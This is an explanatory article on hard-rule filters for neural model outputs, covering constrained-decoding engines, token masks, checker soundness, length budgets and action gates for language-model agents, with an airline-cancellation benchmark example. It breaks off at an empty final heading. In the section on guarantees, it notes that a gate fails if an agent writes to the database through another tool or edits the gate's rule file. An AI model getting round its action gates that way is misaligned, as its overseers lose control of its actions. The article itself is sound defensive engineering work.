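# Hard-Rule Filters on Neural Model Outputs: What They Guarantee and Where They Fail

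## What is a symbolic filter, and where does it act on a model's output?

A symbolic filter is a program that checks a neural model's output before it is used, and removes, blocks or replaces any output that breaks a fixed rule. The model produces candidate outputs with a measure of how likely each one is, and the filter applies a yes-or-no test to them. Engineers use these filters to make language models write code that compiles, to keep impossible records out of medical datasets, and to stop software agents from taking actions such as refunding a non-refundable ticket.

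A neural model usually scores many possible answers rather than returning just one. An image classifier scores every label it has. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, a decoding program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special end token. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model also has a distribution over complete outputs, though it is too large to write out in full.

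This procedure does not rule out any output. If training reduces the probability of a malformed reply to one in ten thousand, a service that sends a million replies a day will still send about a hundred malformed ones daily.

### Hard rules, soft penalties and learned judges

A hard rule is a condition that an output either meets or breaks. The filter removes any output that breaks the rule, even if the model gave it the highest score.

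The older alternative is a soft penalty. Developers add a term to the training loss that grows as the output strays from the rule, so the network learns to stray less. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, object that this does not guarantee that outputs follow the rule, especially on inputs unlike the training data, and that outputs often miss it slightly even on familiar inputs. Their own method attaches the rule to the network as a final layer, a filter that replaces non-compliant outputs instead of discarding them. In one of their small examples, the rule requires the first of two numbers to be at least as large as the second. The network produces (3, 5), and the layer changes this to (4, 4), the nearest pair that complies.

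Developers can also use a second model as the check, for instance a language model that checks whether a proposed action complies with company policy. Such a judge can handle rules that nobody knows how to write as code, such as "be courteous", but it also makes errors. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) distinguish a judge, which is another stochastic model call, from a deterministic check, which always returns the same verdict on the same input and whose code anyone can read to find out why.

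Some systems are only partly symbolic. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model call turns a customer-service policy into one Boolean expression per tool, built from yes/no questions, and a separate reviewer model answers those questions about each proposed action. The expression is a hard rule, but its inputs are a model's answers, so a factual mistake by the reviewer can produce the wrong verdict.

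### One cancellation, three rules

*τ²-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark in which a language-model agent serves a simulated customer and uses software tools to read and change a database. Its airline policy has an exact rule for cancellations. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human. Otherwise the agent may cancel if at least one of these holds:

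- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline itself cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is business class;
- the customer has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes a full trace of one such request. A customer named Amelia Rossi wants to cancel reservation SI5UKW, a basic-economy trip from Miami to Phoenix, and get a refund. She bought it without insurance on 11 May 2024, and the benchmark's current date is 15 May. She says she will not accept a refusal. The model proposes the call `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="SI5UKW")`.

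To be acceptable, that output must pass three rules of different kinds. It passes the rule on form because it is a cancellation call that software can parse, with the right tool name and the right argument. It passes the rule on the value inside the call because reservation SI5UKW exists. It fails the policy rule because none of the four conditions holds.

Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the next. Reddy and colleagues explain that the cancellation tool may well test the first two, by confirming that the reservation exists before it sets the status to "cancelled", and still not check the fare. The benchmark's policy text includes a warning to the agent about this. A forbidden cancellation therefore goes through without an error message, and the transcript looks like a success. When Reddy and colleagues ran the airline tasks with gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78%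 of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. An output can also fail an earlier check while meeting the later conditions. "Please cancel my business-class trip" refers to a real reservation under a fare that allows cancelling, but no booking system can execute it, because it is an English sentence.

The same three kinds of rule also appear outside airlines. Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, had language models generate fictional lung-cancer records and checked each one for complete fields (form), at least one term from a standard clinical vocabulary (valid value), and consistency with the official staging rules (the counterpart of policy). Under those rules, a cancer that has spread to distant organs is always stage IV, so a record that reports distant spread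 and stage I is impossible even if every field is filled in and every term is spelled correctly. Of 512 unfiltered records, 29.9% failed the field check and 20.1% broke the staging rules. In the filtered run, however, the staging check removed no records that had passed the field check, because the one model that produced contradictions also left fields out of the same records. Another model could produce complete records that still break the staging rules.

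### Three places to put the filter

The simplest place to apply a filter is after the model has finished. The checker has the complete output and can be any program, such as a parser, a database lookup, or a compiler with a test suite. If the output fails, the filter can discard it or request another. If the model produced several candidates, the filter can drop the failures and keep the highest-scoring one left, which is known as reranking. This requires no access to the model's internals. The drawback is that each rejection discards a whole generation, and the next attempt may fail in the same way. For Rossi's request, the filter would parse the call, look up SI5UKW, read the fare and reject the call, and the model might well propose it again.

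A filter can also act while the model is still writing, which is called constrained decoding. At each step the checker produces a token mask, the list of next tokens that it allows, and every other token gets probability zero, as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes. This check is harder because the checker has to determine whether an unfinished fragment can still become valid output. Nagy and colleagues illustrate this with the toy task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. If the model has written "1+2", another digit is allowed even though 2 is even, because the text could continue as "1+221". A plus sign is not allowed, because it would fix the 2 as a number in the sum.

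In the airline case a mask can force the tool name and the brackets. It can force a real reservation too, if the developer gives it the reservation numbers on the customer's profile. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) calls a rule set of this sort an input-dependent grammar, and with a fixed grammar it held a model's output to a catalogue of 2.7 million entity names. A rejection costs very little here, since decoding moves on to another token and no finished text goes to waste. The costs lie elsewhere. The check runs at every token, which takes some ingenuity to do fast, and the filter needs the model's next-token probabilities, which commercial services did not expose when that paper appeared. (Some providers now enforce formats on their own side.)

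The mask can also cause a less obvious error. If Rossi mistypes her reservation number, the mask prevents the model from repeating her typo. If the mask also allows only a cancellation call, the model will write a different number that does exist. The paper similarly notes that the grammar in its own parsing task guarantees a valid parse tree but not necessarily a correct one.

The last place a filter can act is after the model has made a decision but before that decision takes effect, where the filter serves as a gate. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". If it returns "reject", the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result.

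A gate is well suited to policy rules because it has access to the current state, and the same call can be forbidden now and allowed a minute later. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports an example from the airline tasks. Basic-economy passengers may not change flights, but they may upgrade their cabin and then change flights. The agent requested the flight change before the upgrade, and the gate refused it. A check on the text of the call alone could not have determined whether the change was allowed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes scenarios in which a customer relabels an accidental booking as a "change of plans" or keeps pushing for an exception, but eligibility still depends on the reservation.

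Almost all of the policy can be checked against the database, but the insurance condition depends on why the customer wants to cancel, which only the conversation supplies. A gate can check whether the stated reason is on the covered list, but not whether the customer is telling the truth.

Gates also differ in what data they use. The gate in *LedgerAgent* checks a ledger of the records the agent has retrieved so far, not the database itself, so its verdicts can be only as well informed as the agent's lookups. The verdict can be "allow", "revise" or "block", and "revise" returns the violated rule to the model so that it can try again. If a rule demands explicit evidence that the ledger lacks, the verdict is "revise". Otherwise, Uddin and colleagues do not count a missing record as a violation.

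When the gate rejects a call, the agent uses up a turn of the conversation and must then try something else. In Rossi's case, the agent explained the policy and escalated to a supervisor after the gate blocked the call. The reservation stayed unchanged, which the benchmark scores as a success. On one task in Reddy and colleagues' trials, however, the agent repeatedly got the same rejection and failed all five attempts, although their gates raised the success rate across the whole benchmark.

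Developers can combine the positions. For the airline, the obvious design seems to be a mask for the form of the call and the reservation number, and a gate for the fare.

### Sound checkers, complete checkers and surviving mass

Every filter contains a checker, the program that decides whether to accept an output. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid outputs, and complete if it accepts every valid output. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) describe how checkers for program code can fail in either respect. An unsound checker accepts programs that are not part of the target language, and an incomplete one rejects programs that are.

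For the cancellation rule, a checker that allows only unflown business-class tickets is sound, because the policy permits every cancellation it allows. It is also very incomplete, because it rejects the economy passenger who booked an hour ago. A checker that tests only whether the reservation exists is complete, because it never blocks a legitimate cancellation, but it is unsound because it allows Rossi's. One that tests whether the customer has insurance but not the reason for cancelling is also unsound, and a developer could easily miss the error. Either property is trivial to get alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything, but getting both takes work.

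An audit by Reddy and colleagues found an incomplete checker by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. Their cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which the reference solution made. Their baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the reference solution did make. These figures are evidence only about completeness. They don't prove that the cancellation gate is sound, because a count of blocks leaves out any forbidden cancellations the gate allowed. The method is also a little crude, since it would have counted the gate's correct block on the passenger who changed flights before upgrading as wrongful, because the reference solution makes the same call later.

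The remaining quantity, surviving mass (written Z), depends on both the model and the filter. It is the total probability that the unfiltered model assigns to outputs that pass the filter. Suppose that Rossi also holds a business-class reservation, BZ4QRT, and that the system requires the next output to be a cancellation call. Suppose also that the model's probabilities are as follows (the second reservation and all the numbers are invented).

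| Possible output | Probability | Form | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, I'll cancel that for you" | 0.10 | fails | – | – |
| Cancel SI5UKX (no such reservation) | 0.05 | passes | fails | – |
| Cancel SI5UKW (basic economy) | 0.80 | passes | passes | fails |
| Cancel BZ4QRT (business class) | 0.05 | passes | passes | passes |

With the form rule alone, Z is 0.90. Adding the value rule lowers it to 0.85, and adding the fare rule lowers it to 0.05. A filter that discards and retries needs 1/Z attempts on average, which is twenty with all three rules. The output that passes them is a cancellation of a trip that Rossi never mentioned. The benchmark's policy would forbid this, since it requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes the database, so a checker that encodes only the fare conditions is unsound against the policy as a whole. The better repair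 is probably to count a plain refusal as a valid output.

The share of samples that pass the filter gives an estimate of Z, which can't be calculated exactly because nobody can sum the probabilities of all possible replies. Challa and colleagues accepted 340 of 512 records (66.4%) under their full set of rules. The share was 100% for GPT-4o, 87.5% for Llama-3.3-70B and 22.9% for ClinicalCamel-70B, so ClinicalCamel-70B needed more than four attempts on average for each usable record. These shares are averages over many prompts, and Z can differ considerably between prompts. GPT-4o's score is also somewhat inflated, because OpenAI's interface already enforced well-formed JSON before the filter ran and the count excludes another 64 calls that returned nothing.

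## How does constrained decoding decide which tokens to allow?

Constrained decoding has to apply a rule about finished text while the text is still unfinished. Engineers call the software that computes token masks an engine. Most engines run the same loop, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, set out in general form:

1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the rule into a checker that can read text piece by piece.
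2. At each step the checker finds the tokens that keep the text completable. The mask allows a token *v* after the text *x* if there is some further text *y* such that *x*, *v* and *y* joined together obey the rule.
3. The model computes a score for every token. The engine sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The engine rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p* the model's probability, each allowed token gets *p*(*v*) divided by the sum of *p* over *A*.
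5. The decoding program picks one of the allowed tokens as usual, and the loop repeats. The mask allows the end token only when the text is already valid.

Any output that reaches the end token obeys the rule, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves formally. The paper also proves that the mask depends only on which texts are valid, not on how somebody wrote the grammar down. Two correct engines therefore compute identical masks, and a developer can choose between them on speed. (Rescaling step by step does shift the model's preferences among valid outputs, so the result is not in general the model's own distribution restricted to them.)

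### One step, with numbers

A simple rule might require the output to be a single digit from 1 to 9 followed by a closing brace. Written as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, the rule is `[1-9]\}`. The engine turns this into a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is labelled with the characters that allow a move along it. This automaton needs only three states, "start", "digit read" and "done".

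Suppose the model gives five tokens the following probabilities. To test a token, the checker follows its characters along the arrows.

| Token | Model's probability | Path through the automaton | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| " 3" (with a leading space) | 0.60 | no arrow for a space | 0 |
| "3" | 0.25 | start → digit read | 0.71 |
| "2}" | 0.10 | start → digit read → done | 0.29 |
| "12" | 0.03 | start → digit read, then no arrow for "2" | 0 |
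| "one" | 0.02 | no arrow for "o" | 0 |

The mask allows only "3" and "2}". Their probabilities add up to 0.35, so the engine divides each probability by 0.35 so that they sum to 1. If the program picks "3", the next mask allows only the closing brace. If it picks "2}", the next mask allows only the end token.

A token must have a path that ends in a state from which "done" is still reachable, or the model would get stuck later. Every state in this automaton can reach "done", but in a larger one the engine has to find any states that can't and remove them beforehand.

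Because the states are few and fixed, the engine can do all this work in advance. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the method of the Outlines library, which goes through the vocabulary once and stores the tokens that each state allows. Finding the mask during generation is then a table lookup. In one of the paper's examples, a small GPT-2 model gives "about 1895" as Noam Chomsky's birth year. The pattern `\s*19[0-9]{2}` restricts the reply to a year from 1900 to 1999, which rules out 1895 but still allows 99 wrong years.

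### Why nested text needs a stack

A finite automaton cannot handle text that nests with no limit on depth. JSON, the data format of most tool calls, lets lists and objects contain further lists and objects, and their brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened. After `{"trip": [{"seats": [12`, the brackets must close as `]}]}`. The automaton's only memory is its current state, so it would need a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket, there are about 2,000 such sequences up to ten levels deep, and each further level roughly doubles the number.

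For this kind of text, engineers write a context-free grammar, a set of rules that may refer to themselves ("a list contains values, and a value may be a list"). A pushdown automaton recognises text that follows the grammar. It is a finite automaton with a stack, a pile of marks where only the top one is directly accessible. The automaton adds a mark at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket. A flat schema with a fixed set of fields doesn't need a context-free grammar or a stack. *SGLang* (2023) compiles such schemas into regular expressions and runs them on a finite automaton.

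The stack makes the lookup table harder to build. For example, the token `]}` is valid only when the innermost open bracket belongs to a list and the next one out belongs to an object. The parser's state alone doesn't determine whether the token is valid, and there are too many possible stacks to include them all in the table.

Parsers for real languages add another complication because they work on terminals, such as a number, a variable name or a plus sign. A component called a lexer first groups characters into these terminals. The model's tokens follow different boundaries, so one token may hold part of a terminal or several at once, as "2}" holds both a digit and a brace.

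Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, deal with this by precomputing which sequences of terminals each token could produce. In their example language, the terminal B is an "a" followed by b's, the terminal C is an "a" followed by c's, and a valid text alternates B, C, B, C. At the start of the text, the token "aba" completes one B ("ab") and begins another terminal, which could become either B or C, so the table stores both BB and BC. The grammar permits BC, so the mask allows the token. To build a mask during decoding, the parser checks the short list of terminal sequences against the grammar and looks up the tokens that can produce the permitted ones.

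### When the mask forbids the usual spelling

In the table above, the model gave 0.60 to the token " 3" and 0.25 to "3", so the answer 3 had a total probability of 0.85. The mask forbids the leading space, which makes no difference to the answer's meaning. But removing " 3" lowers the probability of 3 to 0.71 and raises the probability of 2 from 0.10 to 0.29.

With greedy decoding, the answer in this example is still 3. But suppose the model had put 0.80 on " 3" and only 0.05 on "3". The mask would then leave "2}" with two thirds of the probability, and the output would be 2, although the model had given 3 eight times the probability of 2. This can happen because " 3" and "3" are unrelated entries in the model's vocabulary, even though a reader would barely notice the space. *Lost in Space* (2025) makes this point about leading spaces in general. Letting the rule accept an optional space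 fixes the problem. Under the original numbers, 0.95 of the probability then survives and 3 keeps 0.89 of it, the same advantage over 2 that it had without the mask.

The engine can cause similar damage even when the rule is fine. Some early engines allowed only tokens that matched the next terminal by itself, which forbids every token that spans two terminals, such as "2}" here. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the effect by having Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, solve school arithmetic problems and write its solutions as JSON. The model solved 41.5% of the problems without constraints, 30.8% with this kind of mask, and 41.8% with a mask that also allowed tokens spanning several terminals. Both masks enforced the same grammar, so the loss of nearly eleven points came from how the engine treated token boundaries.

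Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the better kind of mask minimally invasive, meaning that the constrained model can still generate any valid output that the unconstrained model can generate for the same prompt. Templates fail this test because the engine inserts fixed text, such as field names, without running the model, and a separate tokeniser decides how to split that text. For one short JSON answer, they measured a perplexity of about 25 for templated output, against 4.17 for what the model wrote freely. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, with 1 as the minimum, and they point out that it is not the same as quality.

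A partial remedy is token healing, in which the engine removes the last token before the join and the model generates a replacement that must begin with the removed characters. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found mixed results for it on prompts that stop partway through a token. In the same tests, ByteSampler, which samples bytes instead of tokens, produced the expected continuation every time. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* used a simpler workaround for runs of opening brackets, which a tokeniser can split in several ways, by putting spaces between the brackets in the grammar. The paper acknowledges that this is unprincipled and depends on the tokeniser.

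The mask can also lead the model to use an unusual tokenisation, even when it forbids nothing it should allow. A tokeniser splits a given text in one standard way, and the model sees almost nothing else in training. But a grammar constrains only the characters, so it allows "house" as one token or as three. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) reports a case in which greedy decoding narrowly favoured a single-space token where the standard tokenisation has a token for a longer run of spaces. The model then continued in small tokens, writing "house" as "h", "ous" and "e". The text was valid but used about 40% more tokens. Software with slightly different rounding produced the standard tokenisation.

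In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu, Ahia and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts in randomly chosen tokenisations across 20 benchmarks, and instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance. Stronger models were generally more robust. Models without instruction tuning treated the odd pieces as misspellings, imitated them and began to produce nonsense. This suggests that the 2024 result overstates the danger for a good modern chat model. But Zheng and colleagues varied the tokenisation of the text that models read, while a mask affects the text they write. *Are you going to finish that?* treats these as separate abilities.

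### Keeping the mask fast

The simplest way to compute a mask is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary, but this is slow. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000, and the engine needs a new mask at every step. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, each step lasts only 10 milliseconds. The version of Outlines that Park and colleagues tested checked tokens one by one for programming languages, and it took 13.7 seconds per generated token on a Java grammar.

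Engines save time in a few ways. LLGuidance, the engine behind the Guidance library, arranges the vocabulary in a tree by shared prefixes, so rejecting "x" also rejects every token that starts with "x". For each parser state, XGrammar sorts the tokens in advance into those that are always acceptable, never acceptable, or dependent on the stack, and tests only the last group at run time. GreatGramma, Park and colleagues' engine, combines this sorting with the table of terminal sequences.

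Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) eliminate the stack-dependent group in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. They prove that, for any token, a finite automaton can read the parser's stack and determine whether the token is acceptable. For `]}`, the automaton would check that the top mark is a list and the one below it is an object. They then merge the automata for all tokens into one, in which each final state corresponds to a complete, precomputed mask. At each step, the engine reads the stack once and retrieves the mask, regardless of vocabulary size.

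The table gives average times with Llama 3's vocabulary.

| Engine | Mask per token, Java | Mask per token, JSON schemas | Preprocessing, Java | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 13.7 s | – | 2.5 s | Park and colleagues |
| SynCode | 49 ms | – | 38 min | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | 25 ms | – | 2.8 min | Park and colleagues |
| XGrammar | 310 ms | 26 ms | – | Li and colleagues |
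| LLGuidance | 1.4 ms | 0.07 ms | – | Li and colleagues |
| Parser-stack classification | 0.0024 ms | 0.0023 ms | 7.8 min | Li and colleagues |

The two groups used different machines, but Li and colleagues also timed GreatGramma on Java and got 21 milliseconds, so the figures are roughly comparable. Each group was testing its own engine against competitors.

Parser-stack classification moves computation into preprocessing. This takes about half a minute for a JSON schema, and up to 1.3 hours and about 250 GiB of memory for a full SQL grammar, but it runs only once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary. For a new JSON schema on small models, Li and colleagues calculate that decoding must run for 20 to 40 seconds to make up the preprocessing time relative to LLGuidance. A service that receives a new schema with every request would never make up that time. It would also gain little,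 since LLGuidance takes only 0.07 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond step. The gains are large for programming languages, with small models and with many requests running at once.

With agents, by contrast, the rules change constantly, because each request may come with a different set of tools, each with its own schema. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed *XGrammar-2* for this case. The engine lets the model write free text until a tag appears, such as the opening of a call to `get_weather`, then enforces that tool's schema, then returns to free text. It prepares the slowest masks while the model is still reading the prompt, and builds the others only when generation reaches the parser states that need them. When two schemas share parts, it reuses the masks for those parts. The team reports compilation more than six times faster than earlier engines, with almost no overall slowdown.

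That claim seems inconsistent with the 26 milliseconds per token in the table, probably because of how the test was designed. The parser-stack group used 1,000 schemas with only three or four documents each, on a single processor thread, so an engine that builds its masks on demand had little chance to reuse them. In a serving system, much of the mask building can also overlap with the model's computation.

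Whatever their speed, engines should produce the same masks, and they mostly do. In the parser-stack group's tests, nearly all of them handled more than 99% of the samples correctly. The exceptions were incomplete in practice. Formatron rejected a third of valid SQL queries, apparently because it did not allow a renamed column, and LLGuidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex. GreatGramma's lexer is also known to misread the end of the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the operator `>>` instead of two closing brackets, because it always takes the longest possible terminal.

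### From grammar to types

A context-free grammar cannot express every rule of a programming language. Whether a variable exists, and whether it holds a number or text, depends on declarations that may be hundreds of lines away. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) keeps the same decoding loop but replaces the parser with an automaton whose states also carry this type information.

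The difficult part is still checking whether the partial program can be completed. Suppose a program declares `n` as a number and the model has written `let n: number = name`, where `name` is text. Ending the line there would be a type error, but it can continue as `name.length`, which is a number. The mask must therefore allow a full stop and forbid a semicolon. To work this out, the checker searches for a chain of operations that leads from text to a number, trying the operations available on text, then those available on their results, and so on.

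The design depends on what the paper calls the prefix property: from every state the automaton can reach, some path leads to a complete, well-typed program. If this property holds, the checker only has to test whether any state remains after the next token. But the search for chains could go on forever, because a function may return a function that returns another function. To guarantee that the search stops, the algorithm skips some of these higher-order types, which rarely occur in practice. The checker is therefore sound but incomplete, so the model cannot write some correct programs.

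### Models that do not write from left to right

All of this assumes that the text so far has no gaps, which isn't true for diffusion language models. They start with a row of blanks, predict a distribution for every blank at once, fill in a few, and repeat, often placing later words before earlier ones. This makes constrained decoding harder because the checker has to judge text that still has blanks, and because the model picks several tokens at once without coordinating them.

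In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) illustrate the second with a rule that accepts only real numbers. A full stop can appear in the first position, as in ".1", or in the second, as in "1.". A mask applied to each position separately would allow a full stop in both, so the model could produce "..", which is not a real number.

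The simplest response is to force the model to write from left to right and use an ordinary engine. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on C++ problems in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*. With LLaDA-8B, the share of syntactically correct programs fell from 74.2% without constraints to 66.3%. Forced out of its normal order, a model could repeat the same `if` statement until it ran out of space. With another model, Dream-7B, the share rose from 76.2% to 83.1%.

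An earlier method by Mündler and colleagues keeps the model's own order and tests whether the gaps can be filled. To make the test feasible, it assumes that a gap can hold any number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. If the model has written `for (`, a one-token blank and `)`, the method accepts the closing bracket, even though a C++ loop of that form needs two semicolons between the brackets, which normally take two tokens.

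Their own method tests each token the model proposes by filling the blanks before it ten times with guesses drawn from the model's own predictions, then running a normal parser on each result. If at least one result can still become a valid program, the engine accepts the token, so every accepted token comes with an example of how the text could continue. The engine can also reject a valid token, because all ten guesses can miss. In a trial on C++ fragments that were known to be completable, ten guesses found a valid filling about 97–98% of the time. After five rejections in a row, the engine copies in the last filling that passed and continues from there. With this method, LLaDA-8B reached 90.9% correct syntax on the C++ problems and Dream-7B reached 96.0%.

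Dang and Ermon object that such guessing cannot guarantee a valid output within a fixed number of tries, so they compute the probabilities exactly. Suppose the model in the real-number example gives "1" and "." a probability of 0.5 each in both positions. Either character can follow "1", but only "1" can follow ".", so half of the continuations after "." are invalid. The algorithm works backwards from the end and weights each first character by the share of its continuations that are valid, which gives "1" a probability of two thirds and "." one third. The three valid results, "11", "1." and ".1", are then equally likely, and ".." never appears.

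They tested this on function calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Dream-7B's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding. With random sampling it rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, because fewer than a third of the unconstrained samples followed the format. A straightforward version of the algorithm more than doubled the running time, while a version that repeatedly splits the sequence in half and processes the halves in parallel added 4%.

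The rule must be expressible as a finite automaton, which excludes full context-free grammars. Even when a rule can be expressed this way, the automaton can be too large. For small Sudoku puzzles, Dang and Ermon enforced the grid layout and the given numbers, but not the rule against repeating a number in a row, because that would have required an exponentially larger automaton.

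## What can a filter guarantee, and under what conditions?

A hard-rule filter guarantees that no released output breaks the encoded rule, provided that the checker is sound, every output passes through the checker before anything uses it, and generation finishes. This follows because the filter releases only what the checker accepts, and a sound checker accepts only outputs that follow the rule. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so it holds equally for badly trained and well-trained models.

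The guarantee covers only the rule as encoded, which may not be the intended rule. An output that satisfies the rule can also be incorrect, such as a wrong birth year that fits the required pattern.

An unsound checker lets invalid outputs through. Constrained decoding makes this harder to avoid because, as Nagy and colleagues point out, no algorithm can always determine whether a partial program has a valid completion, even for rules that are easy to check on a finished program. For such rules an engine has to approximate. If the approximation is too strict, the model can't produce some valid programs. If it is too lenient, the model may continue from text that has no valid completion. A sound check on the finished text still blocks invalid output, but generation then has to backtrack or fail.

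A checker guarantees nothing about an output that bypasses it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if it recognises every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's code or memory. For a software agent, a gate on the cancellation tool achieves little if the agent can use another tool to write directly to the database, or can edit the file that contains the gate's rules.

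### When the text reaches the length limit

Deployed decoders stop at a token limit, so the caller receives a fragment if the text is not yet complete. An ordinary token mask does not prevent this, because it allows a token whenever some valid completion exists, however long that completion is. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps writing opening braces. The mask allows each brace because the closing braces could still follow, but the text reaches the limit before they do. As far as Dang and colleagues know, this gap exists in Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's own service. The standard definitions do not address this gap either. Zhang and colleagues define a reliable constraint as one under which every partial output can still become valid, and note that they ignore the maximum length,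 as most earlier work does.

An engine can close the gap by counting tokens. Let need(*c*) be the smallest number of tokens that completes the text from state *c*:

- need(*c*) = 0 if the text is already valid;
- otherwise, need(*c*) is the minimum, over the allowed tokens *t*, of 1 + need(*c* after *t*).

With *r* tokens left, a budget mask allows a token *t* only if 1 + need(*c* after *t*) is at most *r*.

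If every bracket and digit is a separate token, the shortest completion of the unfinished text `{"trip": [{"seats": [12` is `]}]}`, which takes four tokens. With five tokens left, the model may still write another digit, since that leaves four for the brackets. It may not write a comma, because a comma requires another value and the total would be at least six. With four tokens left, the model may write only the closing bracket `]`.

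*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that this mask always yields a valid output, for any model and sampling method, if the shortest valid output fits the budget. With any looser mask, some model would produce an invalid output. On the paper's schemas, the budget made no difference until the last 17 to 38 tokens. If the shortest valid output is too long, the decoder can report this before it starts.

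Finding the exact minimum number of tokens needed to finish an output can take a lot of computation, so *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) approximates it for JSON. Its engine works out in advance how few tokens each part of the grammar requires, then adds up the parts that are still open. Each estimate corresponds to a real sequence of tokens, so the engine never allows a token that wouldn't fit, though it may forbid one that would. The resulting JSON is syntactically complete but may lack content, because a model that has used up its token budget on the first few fields has to close the object with little in the rest. To reduce this problem, Kato and Tarashima combine the mask with search methods that explore several continuations before choosing one.

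Raising the token limit doesn't help much. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports JSON experiments with limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens, up to 40 times the paper's default, and the share of outputs that satisfied the schema barely changed. The paper attributes this to the ordinary mask, which doesn't push the model to finish, so the model can keep opening nested objects. That is probably only part of the explanation, because some engines reached 100% valid JSON syntax, which means no outputs were cut off in the middle, and still missed the schema.

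Another simple approach is to reserve a fixed number of tokens for closing the text. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) covers models that translate sentences into graphs of their meaning, written as text. In one format, closing a truncated graph took at most eight tokens, mostly brackets, so a small reserve was enough. In another it took up to 40, and reserving that many can leave too little room for some of the graph's content.

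A filter that checks finished outputs can also fail to finish, because it may reject every attempt. With full training data, only 4.4% of the outputs in the same paper failed the check, and regenerating those worked almost as well as constraining the decoder. With only 600 training graphs, the failures were concentrated on certain inputs, and for 10.2% of inputs all eight samples were invalid. A system that returns its last attempt in such cases loses the guarantee, so to keep it, the system has to return an error instead of an answer.

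### Which rules a monitor can enforce

For agents, we must also ask whether a rule about a whole sequence of actions can be enforced at all. The theory comes from computer security and is older than language models. Schneider studied monitors that check each step of a program and stop it before a step that would break a rule, as firewalls and operating systems do.

Such a monitor observes only the current run, so it can't enforce a rule like "no information flows from *x* to *y*", which depends on what values *y* would have taken in other possible runs. It can't observe future steps either, so it has to stop a run that already breaks the rule, even if later steps would have brought the run back into compliance. And it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any rule enforceable under these limits is a safety property, meaning that every violation is visible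 in some finite stretch of behaviour.

"Never pay an invoice twice" is a safety property. For each invoice, the monitor needs only two states, "unpaid" and "paid". The first payment moves the invoice to "paid". That state has no transition for another payment, so the monitor stops the program before it can pay the invoice again.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property. The confirmation could still come after any wait, so a monitor can never conclude that the program has broken the rule. Schneider's example is a seller who has to provide a service after taking payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else first, but it can't make the seller provide the service. The airline policy from the first section contains a similar rule. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, a gate can block the cancellation, but it can't make the agent hand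 the case to a human.

A requirement that something eventually happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline, because a violation then occurs at a definite moment. But some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because time keeps passing after it stops the program. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program in time, though the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

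The theorem implies that several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so a developer can write a complicated policy as a collection of simple gates. It also implies that a monitor that enforces a stricter version of a rule enforces the original. Even a monitor that permits nothing enforces the original rule, so enforcement alone is a poor measure of a filter.

### Holding actions back

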